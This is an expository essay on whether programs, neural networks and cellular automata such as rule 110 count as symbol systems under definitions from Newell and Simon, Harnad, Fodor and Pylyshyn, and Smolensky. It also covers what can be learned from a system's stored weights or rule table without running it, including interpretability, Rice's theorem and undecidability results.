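# Whether neural networks and cellular automata are symbolic systems, and whether their stored contents can be read without running them

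## Programs, networks and cellular automata: what each one stores

Programs, neural networks and cellular automata all compute. A program is a text of instructions, which a person usually writes. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants usually come from training, an automatic fitting process. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all update together, repeatedly, by one small rule. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades over whether networks work with symbols, as programs appear to. A more practical question, which also applies to automata, is how much anyone can learn about such a system from what it stores, before it runs.

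A system's stored state is what exists before it runs: a program's text, a network's weights, or an automaton's rule table. Its running state exists only during a run. Static reading means drawing conclusions about a system from its stored state without running it on any input.

### A program

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* uses a classroom as its opening example. Students sit in a row, and a student wears a hat in the next class if exactly one of the two neighbours has a hat on now. A program for the student in seat *i* could contain these lines, where `!=` means "differs from":

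```
left_hat  = row[i - 1]
right_hat = row[i + 1]
next_hat  = (left_hat != right_hat)
```

The three lines are stored state. The values that `left_hat` and `right_hat` hold while the program works on one seat are running state, and they vanish or change when it moves to the next seat. Before a run, a compiler often translates the text into a binary, a file of numerical machine instructions, and usually discards the variable names.

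### A cellular automaton

The classroom is already a cellular automaton. The encyclopedia's general definition has four parts: a lattice of cells, a finite set of states, a local neighbourhood for each cell, and a fixed rule that turns the states in the neighbourhood into the cell's next state. In the simplest one-dimensional case a cell is 0 or 1 and its neighbourhood is itself and the cells on either side. That allows eight neighbourhood patterns, so a table of eight entries settles everything, and there are 256 possible tables. Stephen Wolfram, who surveyed them in the 1980s, numbered each table by reading its eight outputs as a binary number. The hat rule is rule 90. Rule 110 has this table:

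| Neighbourhood now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell's next value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, states the same rule in words: a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and all other cells stay the same.

Take a row of eight cells, 00010111. The end cells need neighbours too, and a common convention, which Martínez, Adamatzky and McIntosh (2016), in *A Computation in a Cellular Automaton Collider Rule 110*, also follow, is to join the ends, so that cell 8 sits to the left of cell 1. This particular row contains each of the eight patterns exactly once, so a single update uses the whole table:

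| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbourhood | 100 | 000 | 001 | 010 | 101 | 011 | 111 | 110 |
| Next value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The new row is 00111101, and the next update starts from there.

The stored state here is just the eight bits of the rule table. The rows are running state, and the starting row is the input. To make rule 110 imitate a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer), Cook encodes the machine and its data in the starting row and leaves the table unchanged. Nobody could tell from the table alone which machine rule 110 was about to imitate.

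### A neural network

A neural network consists of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds the products to another stored number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. Stanford's lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* give an example with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, bias 0.5, and inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, which produce a total of 0.87. The sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns this total into an output of 0.70. The rectified linear function, or ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its output is 0.87. Because the same stored numbers give different results under different functions, a list of weights is of little use without the network's architecture, which specifies the number of units, how they connect and which functions they apply.

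A unit's activation is its output for a given input. In a feedforward network, activations pass only from input to output. The textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* describes such networks as mappings without feedback connections.

A lecture from Wellesley College has a network small enough to work by hand. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, feeds both to two intermediate ("hidden") units, h1 and h2, and combines those in an output, y:

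- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = h1 − 2·h2

The stored state is nine numbers: four input weights, all equal to 1, hidden biases of 0 and −1, output weights of 1 and −2, and an output bias of 0. When x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, h1 is 2, h2 is 1, and y = 2 − 2 = 0. When x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, h1 is 1, h2 is 0, and y is 1. Two zeros give 0. The network therefore computes exclusive or, which is true when exactly one input is 1. The hidden units have the same input weights but different biases, so h1 is active when at least one input is 1, while h2 is active only when both are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same effect in a single unit, where lowering the stored threshold turns a unit for "and" into a unit for "or".

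The hat rule is also "exactly one of the two". If x1 is connected to the left neighbour and x2 to the right, and a copy of the network runs at every seat, its nine numbers give the same results as the three program lines or rule 90's eight-entry table. Gilpin (2019) showed in *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks* that a network of this repeated kind can represent any cellular automaton, with weights that a person can work out by analysing the rule, without training.

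| System | Stored state | Also needed for a run | Running state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | text or binary | a processor or interpreter; input | values of variables |
| Feedforward network | weights, including biases | an architecture; input | activations |
| Cellular automaton | rule table | a starting row | successive rows |

The table compares programs and networks much as the researcher Chris Olah does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), he likens a network's parameters (its weights and biases) to a program binary, its architecture to the machine that runs the binary, and its activations to the program's memory.

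### Three things "reading" can mean

People who disagree about whether weights are readable are often talking about different achievements.

One kind of reading is decoding the format, which means getting the stored numbers out of the file. For rule 110, this only requires writing 110 in binary, and it is hardly more difficult for large networks. Safetensors is a common file format for weights. According to its documentation on Docs.rs, a file begins with eight bytes that state the length of a header. The header follows in plain text and lists the name, number type, shape and position of each array of weights. The raw numbers come after that. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page adds that the file has no executable content. A short script can recover every weight exactly, but the person who runs it may still have no idea what the network does.

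Predicting behaviour is a separate task, and its difficulty varies enormously from one system to the next. For the small network, a little algebra is enough. Its output depends only on the sum of the inputs, *s*. The output is 0 when *s* is negative, *s* when *s* is between 0 and 1, and 2 − *s* when *s* is above 1. These formulas cover every input, including untested ones. They also show that "exclusive or" describes this network correctly only while the inputs are 0 or 1, which the tests on zeros and ones missed. Inputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give 1, for example, and inputs of 3 and 0 give −1.

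Rule 110 is harder to treat this way. MathWorld's *Rule 110* lists the rows that follow a single 1 among zeros, without trailing zeros, as 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and so on; the next row is 110001. Counting the single 1 as the first row, it is hard to guess the fourth row from the first three, or the sixth from the first five. A larger table could give a cell's value ten steps ahead, but that value depends on 21 starting cells, so the table would need 2,097,152 entries. Filling it in amounts to running the rule on every possible combination of those cells, so this is not really static reading.

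Similar tables do not reliably indicate similar behaviour either, because changing one of a table's eight entries can change the kind of pattern a rule produces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares rule 110, which produces complex structures that move along the row, with the eight rules that differ from it in a single entry. By the encyclopedia's classification, three of those eight look chaotic, and the other five settle into uniform, stable or repeating patterns.

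Interpretation means saying what a part stands for. The names `left_hat` and `right_hat` help with this in the program, but they are only notes from the programmer to other people, and the program would run exactly the same if they were `a` and `b`. Olah remarks that "y = x + 5" means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y are, and that their meaning ultimately comes from how the rest of the program uses them. Someone who reverse engineers a binary has to divide the memory into variables and work out what each one means. Olah thinks understanding a network involves almost the same task, since a weight only describes how one activation affects another.

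The numbers in the nine-number network do not by themselves determine which logical function it computes. If 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false", the output is true when exactly one input is true. If 0 stands for "true" and 1 for "false", the same network's output is true when both inputs are true or neither is. Nothing in the file determines which convention to use; that depends on what the inputs and outputs connect to.

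Different sets of weights can also produce the same function. Doubling both input weights of h1 and halving its output weight leaves y unchanged for every input, as does swapping h1 and h2 along with their connections. Gilpin found larger differences of this sort between networks that implement an automaton's rule. One network can match each neighbourhood against its own template, while another narrows down the possibilities layer by layer. A reader who had learned to recognise the rule in the first network might well miss it in the second.

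The essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* points out that a JPEG image or a compiled program also looks like noise in a hex editor (a tool that displays a file's raw bytes), yet nobody concludes that the picture is gone. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a network's numbers contain nothing to find because they look like noise. It does less to show that finding the contents is feasible, because the designers of JPEG wrote down how to turn the bytes back into a picture, and a compiled program once had source code. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah pointed out that training goes straight from an objective to the parameters, with nothing like source code in between. The essay also observes that most of the successful reading so far has been of activations, the network's running state, more than of weights.

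### Levels of description

A neural network running on a laptop is also an ordinary program. Each weight is a pattern of bits, often sixteen, which the processor fetches and multiplies by exact rules. The network's stored numbers are therefore discrete tokens. If a "symbol" is any token that a machine handles by rule, then every such network is symbolic, and so is every weather simulation.

The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* (1992) that "symbol" has two meanings. It sometimes means any token a computation operates on, like a 0 on a Turing machine's tape, but more often it means a token that also represents something. In a network, the tokens are single units and connections, while the things that represent are typically patterns of activity across many units. The two are therefore at different levels of description. A level of description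 is the grain at which somebody chooses to describe a system, such as transistor, number, unit, feature (roughly, a property of the input that the network's activity registers) or concept. Chalmers gives a more recent example in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*. A language model may represent "Biden is president" as a sequence of lists of numbers, one list per word. This can be accurately described either as a string of separate items, one per word, or as arithmetic on numbers that often have no clear meaning individually.

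Chalmers argues that a program in LISP, a language long popular in artificial intelligence, computes at the level of its symbols even though those symbols are made of smaller parts. LISP's basic items are called atoms, such as ELEPHANT, and a computer stores each atom as a pattern of bits that have no meaning individually. He points out that the bits of ELEPHANT always move as a block, and that any other pattern would work equally well as the label. In a neural network's pattern of activity, however, each unit has its own effect on what happens next, so exchanging one pattern for another disrupts the system. If he is right, the relevant level is the one at which the parts make a separate difference, and finding it takes some investigation of the particular system.

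Whether a cellular automaton is symbolic also depends on the level at which it is described. The cells of rule 110 are discrete tokens by definition, but Martínez and colleagues describe the automaton mostly in terms of gliders, localised patterns that travel along the row through many cells. A glider could be a symbol even if no single cell is one.

This raises two questions. The first is by which definitions, and at which level of description, a neural network or a cellular automaton counts as a symbol system. A symbol system builds, stores and transforms structured tokens that people can interpret as standing for things, though writers differ on what else to require. The second is how much a reader can learn from a network's weights or an automaton's rule table alone about what it will do or what it represents.

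## What a system needs in order to count as symbolic

The best-known definitions of a symbol system date from between 1975 and 1990. Most came from attempts to explain human thought, which treated programs and networks as rival models of it. None was designed for classifying machines, but they can be used that way. When two definitions give different results for the same machine, the cause is usually a requirement that only one of them includes.

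### Designation and interpretation

The oldest definition comes from the lecture *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975), which describes a "physical symbol system" as a machine that produces a changing collection of symbol structures over time. A symbol is a physical pattern that can occur as part of such a structure, called an expression. The symbols in an expression are physically related in some way, such as one being next to another. The machine also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions.

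An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in a way that depends on it. In the hat program, `left_hat` designates the left neighbour's hat, because the next value the program computes depends on that hat. A system interprets an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process. A computer interprets the line `next_hat = (left_hat != right_hat)` in this sense.

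Newell and Simon then add five requirements:

- A symbol can designate any expression whatsoever.
- For every process the machine can perform, some expression designates it.
- The machine can create any expression and modify it in any way.
- An expression stays as it is until some process changes or deletes it.
- The machine can hold an essentially unlimited number of expressions.

Designation alone excludes very little. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the room's temperature and switches the furnace on or off, so somebody could say that the strip's position designates the temperature. The five extra requirements exclude far more, including the hat program, which cannot create new expressions or carry them out. The computer that runs the program meets all five. Newell and Simon say that their definition strongly resembles all general-purpose computers, and that it resembles a machine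 that works in LISP even more.

In 1980, Newell defined physical symbol systems as universal machines, which can simulate any possible computation when given the right program (Anderson and Perlis, 2002, *Symbol Systems*). He also defined a symbol by the system that uses it, so almost any pattern can be a symbol if it belongs to a universal machine.

The definition mattered because Newell and Simon based an empirical hypothesis on it. They proposed that any sufficiently large physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence, and that anything that shows general intelligence will turn out to be a physical symbol system. A neural network that showed general intelligence without meeting the definition would refute the second claim.

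In *Is Distributed Connectionism Compatible with the Physical Symbol System Hypothesis?*, Derthick and Plaut (1986) checked some real networks against these conditions. One, by David Touretzky and Geoffrey Hinton, implemented a production system, which is a list of if-then rules that act on a working memory of facts. Each rule had its own units, connected to the units that represented the facts it matched, added or deleted. Derthick and Plaut count this network as a symbol system because a description in terms of rules corresponds directly to its physical structure.

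Derthick and Plaut reach the opposite conclusion about a network by David Rumelhart and James McClelland that turned English verbs into their past tenses. The network learned from pairs of present and past forms and could handle both regular verbs and exceptions such as "sing" and "sang". It stored regularities only in the strengths of connections between small features of sound. Nothing in it designated the process of adding "-ed", so it fails the requirement that expressions designate the machine's processes. They allow that a list of rules might still explain what the trained network does, but they do not think rules adequately explain its gradual learning, which resembles that of a child who uses several past tenses of one verb in the same conversation.

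Memory was the other obstacle, because a network that keeps all its knowledge in its weights has finite capacity and needs training to take in anything new. The production system avoided this by keeping its facts in activations, which change during an ordinary run. According to Derthick and Plaut, universality appeared in that network exactly where control was separate from data. Roughly, the network kept its rules in stored state and its facts in running state.

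### Explicit rules

In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, put together a stricter definition from earlier work on computation. His eight conditions amount to this:

1. The system has physical tokens with arbitrary shapes.
2. Explicit rules govern what happens to the tokens.
3. The rules themselves consist of tokens.
4. The rules respond only to the tokens' shapes and ignore their meanings.
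5. The rules combine and recombine tokens.
6. Some tokens are primitive.
7. Others are strings of primitive tokens.
8. People can interpret the whole system systematically, including its rules.

The rules must be explicit because almost anything behaves as if it followed some rule. Harnad also uses the example of a thermostat, which behaves in accordance with the rule "turn on the furnace if the temperature goes below 70 degrees", even though that rule is not written anywhere inside it.

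A system that meets conditions 2 and 3 contains its rules as strings of tokens. If those strings are in its stored state, a reader who knows the notation can read the rules without running the system. Meeting either of the other two main definitions does not guarantee this.

The conditions may be too strict, though. A Turing machine can have its rules built into its control unit, with no tokens that encode them. A universal Turing machine that simulates it reads the same rules from a tape. Both compute the same function, but only the universal machine clearly satisfies conditions 2 and 3.

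Harnad concludes that neural networks are not symbol systems because they fail conditions 7 and 8. He accepts that people can interpret a network's states individually, but argues that its patterns of connections do not break down and recombine according to a syntax with a systematic meaning.

His definition does not require the symbols to mean anything to the system itself. He argues that in a purely symbolic system they do not, and compares such a system to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where each unknown word is defined only by other unknown words. He proposes a hybrid system as a remedy. A network could learn to recognise horses and stripes from sensory input and attach a name to each, and symbols could then define a zebra as "horse & stripes". Whether a system is symbolic is therefore a separate question from whether its symbols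 have meanings of their own, and an ordinary database program can be fully symbolic by this definition without understanding anything.

### Parts that affect behaviour

Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) criticizes connectionism, the approach that uses networks as models of the mind. Harnad relies on their argument for his verdict. Their definition requires representations with parts, and processes that respond to those parts, but unlike his, it does not require explicit rules.

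They explain this with two machines that both infer A from "A and B". The first is a small network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The second writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, it writes P. On the tape, the expression "A&B" physically contains the expression "A". In the network, the two nodes are causally connected, but neither is part of the other. The "A" in "A&B" is part of the label only, and the network would run the same way with different labels.

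The tape machine is what Fodor and Pylyshyn call a Classical system. Its representations have constituent structure, meaning their parts are also representations, as "dogs" is in "dogs chase cats". The meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and on their arrangement. The machine's operations also depend on that arrangement, so the operation that takes "A&B" to "A" also works on "C&D" and on much longer conjunctions. Fodor and Pylyshyn require the parts to be physically real and to cause the machine's behaviour, so a machine that stored well-formed sentences but used a process that did not depend on their structure would not qualify.

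They also warn against mistaking distributed representation for constituent structure. If a network represents "A&B" by a pattern across a hundred units, the pattern has a hundred parts, but it does not follow that any of those parts, or any group of them, represents A.

Their main argument that the mind is Classical starts from what they call systematicity. English speakers who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". The obvious explanation is that they build both sentences from the same words by the same grammar. Someone who had instead memorised an enormous phrase book could understand one sentence without the other, because each entry can be learned separately. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that thought is systematic too, because people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They infer that the two thoughts have the same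 constituents. A network could have a node for one thought and none for the other, so its architecture does not explain why people never have such gaps.

Fodor and Pylyshyn chose the argument from systematicity partly because it assumes little. An older argument assumes that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences, which connectionists could deny. Systematicity concerns only sentences that everyone can already understand. Fodor and Pylyshyn think it extends to animals as well, and they would bet against finding many that can learn to pick a picture of a square larger than a triangle but not one of a triangle larger than a square.

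Adding more detailed features does not solve the problem. One proposal represented the thought that John loves the girl by a set of features such as "John-agent", "loves" and "the-girl-patient". Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that if "John-agent" is a primitive feature, it has no more connection to "John-patient" than to "has-a-handle". The proposal therefore does not explain why a mind that has "John-agent" always has "John-patient" too.

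The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on whether there are other good explanations. Fodor and Pylyshyn say there seem to be none. One alternative is that a network becomes systematic because its training examples contain many words in many roles. Fodor and Pylyshyn would presumably answer that different training could have left gaps, whereas the design of a Classical system makes the two abilities occur together. That answer is persuasive if systematicity has no exceptions, but less so if it is only a strong tendency. Either way, systematic behaviour is evidence, but not proof, that a machine contains constituents.

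The explanation also depends on words contributing roughly the same meaning wherever they occur. Fodor and Pylyshyn concede that idioms such as "kicked the bucket" break this pattern, but suspect that people overestimate how much meaning varies with context. Some connectionists thought that meaning normally varies with context.

### Units below the level of concepts

One of them was Smolensky, in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). In the traditional approach, he writes, a symbol has the sort of meaning a word has, and a program manipulates it as a unit. In the networks he describes, a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. He calls the activity of a single unit a subsymbol. In the past-tense network, for example, the word "go" is a large pattern over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed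 by backness". No English speaker consciously thinks in such terms. Networks also do arithmetic on subsymbols, whereas programs copy, compare and rearrange symbols.

Smolensky's central hypothesis is that a complete, formal and precise description of such a system is generally feasible only at the level of units. People can still describe the system in terms of concepts, and may find that it follows something close to a rule, but that description will be incomplete, informal or only approximately true. If he is right about a given network, translating its weights into rules about concepts will lose part of its behaviour.

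He said that simulation does not settle the matter. Computers routinely simulate networks, and networks can implement programs. When a program simulates a network, the program's symbols stand for activations and connection strengths, not for verbs or anything else that the network's patterns represent.

Fodor and Pylyshyn, who had seen his paper, were unimpressed by the appeal to finer features, because linguists had long analysed sounds and words into features without giving up symbols. Their objection seems right, since how fine-grained a system's representations are is a separate question from whether they have constituents. A machine could have very fine-grained symbols that combine by strict rules. But the objection does not address the claim that no exact theory exists at the level of concepts.

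Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, thought that the real dispute was over this second claim. They pointed out that connectionists had already tried to build structured representations in networks, so the two camps could not be divided over structure. They agreed with Fodor and Pylyshyn that networks are a theory of how the brain implements thought, but denied that this makes networks irrelevant to psychology. That would follow only if the cognitive level were autonomous, meaning that its theory could be complete without mentioning the implementation. A program written in PROLOG is autonomous in this sense, because a programmer can understand it without knowing what hardware it runs on.

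Chater and Oaksford's best example of a failure of autonomy is a network that represents chimpanzees and gorillas by similar patterns and learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the connections that the chimpanzee pattern uses. The gorilla pattern uses many of the same connections, so the network also tends to treat gorillas as liking onions. This tendency comes from the similarity of the patterns rather than from a rule about apes, and separate learning about gorillas can override it. A conventional program would need an explicit default rule together with its exceptions, and Chater and Oaksford doubt that anyone can list all the exceptions to ordinary generalisations.

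The speed of an implementation also limits which procedures are plausible. Neurons are slow, so some researchers estimated that a mental process lasting under a second has time for only about 100 steps, one after another. Someone who added a million to a million by repeatedly taking 1 from one number and giving it to the other would need a million steps, yet most people can do that sum in less than a second. Chater and Oaksford admit that connectionist accounts of reasoning were still at an early stage, and their case rests on toy examples and on what rival programs had failed to do. They offer a different test of whether a system is symbolic, which is whether anyone can explain its behaviour fully in terms of its symbols.

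### The dispute over ALVINN

In 1993 and 1994 these disagreements intensified over ALVINN, a neural network from Carnegie Mellon University that steered a vehicle along roads. A camera image, reduced to a coarse grid of brightness values, set the activations of its input units. These fed a small number of hidden units, which fed a row of output units that stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. During training, a person drove while a learning procedure adjusted the weights until the network's output matched the person's steering. Nobody gave the network rules about roads, but after training its hidden units responded to such things as a road in a particular position or the edge of a road.

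Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon discussed ALVINN in a 1993 reply to supporters of situated action, who held that much intelligent behaviour comes from close interaction with the environment, without symbols. Vera and Simon replied that these critics had understood "symbol" too narrowly. In their definition, which Anderson and Perlis quote at length, symbols are patterns that the system can compare and find alike or different, and that can designate other symbols, patterns of sensory stimulation or motor actions. The system also has a memory for symbols, takes in stimuli and acts on the world.

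ALVINN might qualify under this definition. A pattern across its hidden units depends on where the road is and determines how the vehicle turns, so it could designate a state of the road. Similarly, an output pattern could designate a turn of the wheel.

Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994), in *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, replied that Vera and Simon had stretched the hypothesis too far by trying to force ALVINN into an "already bulging symbolist tent". Both had a personal stake, since Pomerleau had developed ALVINN and Touretzky had helped to build the production-system network that did count as symbolic. They proposed a different view of representation in networks. The encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* describes their complaint as being about the difference between symbols and signals. If every signal in a machine is a symbol, the hypothesis asserts only that digital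 processes can produce intelligence. Touretzky and Pomerleau remark that everyone except "a dualist or some other sort of mystic" would then take its claim of sufficiency as given.

ALVINN's hidden activations look more like signals than symbols. A slight increase in a hidden unit's activity shifts the output slightly, whereas a small change to the bit pattern of a symbol such as LISP's ELEPHANT produces either a different symbol or an error. ALVINN also fits Vera and Simon's definition less well than it first appears to. Nothing in it tests whether two hidden patterns are the same, and because it is a feedforward network, it keeps no activations from one image to the next and retains experience only in its weights.

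The charge of emptiness is strongest against the broad definition. Newell and Simon's 1975 definition is not empty, since it excludes any machine that cannot create expressions and carry them out. It also appears to exclude ALVINN, so it is hard to see how Simon could keep the original hypothesis, with its strict requirements, and still count ALVINN as a symbol system.

Anderson and Perlis make a similar distinction between two other systems. The first is Pengi, a program that plays a video game and whose internal states stand for things such as "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me". Anderson and Perlis accept these states as symbols because the states denote something, even though what they denote depends on the player's situation. They are much less willing to accept the states of Genghis, a six-legged robot by Rodney Brooks. Two numbers give the position of each leg. One controller adds up how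 far forward the six legs are and sends the total to all of them, so that when one leg swings forward the others push back a little. Another controller moves a leg forward whenever it is in the air. These controllers and a timed signal that lifts three legs at once are enough to make the robot walk. Anderson and Perlis agree that the numbers represent leg positions, but they see no denotation or symbol processing in them. They argue that extending the word "symbol" to cover Genghis would not remove the difference between it and Pengi.

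### Four systems compared

Stephen Wolfram uses "symbolic system" in another sense, for a system that repeatedly rewrites nested expressions by a fixed rule. A rule might turn any expression of the form e[x][y] into x[x[y]], so e[a][b] becomes a[a[b]]. The letters need not stand for anything. Such systems have structured tokens, but the definitions below also require the tokens to represent something.

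The table applies five tests to four systems. An asterisk marks a verdict on a case the cited work does not judge. Where a verdict on ALVINN from Harnad or from Fodor and Pylyshyn has no asterisk, it is their verdict on neural networks in general.

| Test | Rule-based expert program | ALVINN | Cellular automaton with a fixed rule | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newell and Simon: the system can create, keep and carry out expressions | Yes, together with the software that runs it* | No: none of its patterns designates a process it can carry out* | No for the hat rule; yes for rule 110 with a universal machine in its starting row* | Close to yes for its text; limited memory is the main doubt* |
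| Harnad: explicit rules and a systematic interpretation | Yes* | No: it lacks composite tokens with a systematic meaning | Only if the machine looks up its rule as tokens and whole rows have a systematic meaning* | No: its text qualifies, but its rules are not explicit* |
| Fodor and Pylyshyn: constituents that affect behaviour | Yes, if its rules respond to the form of expressions* | No: it lacks constituents | Depends on what the rows represent* | Open: depends on its activations* |
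| Smolensky: an exact account in terms of concepts | Yes | No* | Yes for the hat rule; otherwise depends on what the cells represent* | Probably no* |
| Vera and Simon: patterns that designate stimuli, actions or other symbols | Yes* | Yes | No, unless it has sensors and can act* | Yes* |

An expert program is the easiest case, but whether it counts as symbolic still depends on how it is written. The rule "if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z" works for any three names because it responds to the form of the facts, so it passes Fodor and Pylyshyn's test. A programmer could instead store a single label, `FEVER_AND_RASH`, and connect it to a diagnosis. A human reader sees the word "fever" in the label, but the program never uses that part separately, so it has the same limitation as the network with a node labelled "A&B".

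Whether a cellular automaton counts as symbolic depends mostly on its starting row and on what its cells stand for. In the hat classroom, each cell represents one student's hat, so a row is a list of facts about hats. This gives the row a very simple constituent structure, and the rule responds to how the parts are arranged. But the hat rule fails Newell and Simon's test because no row describes a process that the classroom could carry out. Rule 110 can pass the test when its starting row encodes a universal machine, as Cook's construction allows, although the symbols then belong to the encoded machine and each consists of many cells. A row that represents nothing has no constituents in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. The requirement that a row represent something would be too easy to meet if, as some philosophers argue, any system can take any interpretation.

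A language model does much better than the past-tense network on the requirements that Derthick and Plaut used. A user can define a new word and then use it in instructions, and the model carries out the process that the text describes. The text remains available until something removes it, and the model can add to it. A model can take in only a finite amount of text at once, but outside files can extend that amount, and every real computer has finite memory too. A stricter critic could object that a model sometimes follows instructions inexactly, or that text cannot call up every process in the network.

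Harnad's test gives a different result, because the rules that lead from one word to the next are implicit in the weights. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that his grounding problem concerns only symbolic AI, whereas John Searle's earlier Chinese Room argument is also directed at networks. Someone who denies that language models are symbolic therefore cannot show that the models' words lack meaning by citing the dictionary example alone, and needs a further argument about networks.

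Fodor and Pylyshyn's test is the hardest to apply to a language model. A current model handles both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", which by their reasoning is evidence of constituents. The input text has constituents, since the word "girl" occurs in both sentences. Inside the network, each sentence becomes a set of activations, which might or might not preserve a part that represents the girl and a way of marking who loves whom. Smolensky's tensor product representations, which combine words with their roles by multiplication, are one proposal for how activations could do this. Even if an observer found such a part, the model would count as Classical only if later layers used it, and testing that requires intervening on the running network.

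## What can be proved about reading a system without running it

Knowing a system's whole stored state may not be enough to tell what the system will do. Several theorems show that no general method can answer certain questions about behaviour, even given every line of a program or every entry of a rule table. Other results show that one system can fit several incompatible accounts of what its parts stand for.

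### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to properties that depend only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input, such as whether it computes exclusive or. If some programs have any such property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

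The proof is short. Suppose somebody had a checker that could always tell whether a program computes exclusive or. To find out whether some other program `M` ever stops on an input `w`, they could write this:

```
def test(x1, x2):
    run(M, w)
    return x1 != x2
```

If `M` stops on `w`, `test` then computes exclusive or. If `M` never stops, `test` never returns anything, so it does not compute exclusive or. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether `M` stops on `w`, which Turing proved no method can always do. A similar construction works for every other property that the theorem covers.

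The theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the symbol `!=`, which anyone can check by reading it. It also does not apply to questions with a time limit. For example, we can find out what a program does in its first thousand steps by running it for that long.

Rice's theorem limits checkers that run a program as well as those that only read it. However long the imaginary checker ran the program, it would still fail in some cases. Running a program can show that it stops, but an observer who has waited a year knows only that it has not stopped yet.

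The theorem also does not make any particular program unreadable. Take a program that tries every combination of positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, and stops if it finds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A programmer can understand every line in a minute, but nobody could have said whether the program would stop until Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, which showed that it never does. Knowing what each variable stood for was almost no help in predicting what the program would do.

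That program is about as symbolic as a system can be, with explicit rules and variables that have fixed meanings. Rice's theorem still applies to it, so the theorem cannot distinguish symbolic systems from others. But programmers can choose to write code that is easy to check, for example by using only loops with a fixed number of repetitions, while neural networks are not ordinarily trained to be easy to check.

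### What a rule table settles

Rule 110 has only eight bits of stored state, yet similar limits apply to it. Matthew Cook proved this by using its gliders to build a cyclic tag system, a very simple computer that works on a string of 0s and 1s and has a fixed list of strings to add. At each step it deletes the first symbol of its string. If that symbol was 1, it also adds the current item on the list to the end. Either way it then moves on to the next item, and returns to the top of the list when it runs out. *Computability and Tiling Problems* (2023) uses the list 101, 110, 10 and the starting string 11 as an example, which begins like this:

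| Step | String | First symbol | Current item | Added to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 101 | 101 |
| 2 | 1101 | 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 3 | 101110 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 0111010 | 0 | 101 | nothing |
| 5 | 111010 | 1 | 110 | 110 |

The machine halts if its string becomes empty. With a suitable list, it can simulate a tag system, an older kind of machine that can simulate a universal Turing machine.

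Cook still had to lay out a cyclic tag system in a row of cells. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) explains that groups of gliders represent the symbols of the string, the items on the list and a third kind of object called ossifiers. The string is stationary and reversed, so its first symbol is on the right. Items from the list arrive from the right and meet that symbol. If it is a 1, the new item crosses to the left end of the string, where ossifiers coming from the left turn it into stationary symbols. If it is a 0, the collisions destroy the item.

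Anyone who could always predict whether a given pattern will appear in rule 110 could therefore solve the halting problem. But Cook's construction needs an endless row with repeating patterns on both sides. The eight-cell ring used earlier has only 256 possible rows, so its rows must begin to repeat within 256 updates, and we can answer any question about them with a short run. A ring of 300 cells has more possible rows than the observable universe has atoms, so the guarantee that its rows will repeat is useless in practice.

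Rule 110's table never changes, so the difficulty comes from the starting row. Jarkko Kari proved in 1992 that some questions about tables are undecidable too. An automaton is nilpotent if every starting row eventually turns into the same uniform row, such as all zeros, and no algorithm can decide this for every one-dimensional rule table. Kari's proof uses square tiles with coloured edges, which may touch only where their colours match. Robert Berger had shown in the 1960s that no algorithm can decide, for every set of tiles, whether the set can cover an infinite plane. Kari proved the same for sets in which two neighbouring tiles determine the next one. He then turned each such set into an automaton whose states are the tiles and an error state that spreads. If the tiles can cover the plane, some starting row goes on forever without an error. If they cannot, the error state eventually fills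 every row. A method for deciding nilpotency would therefore solve the tiling problem.

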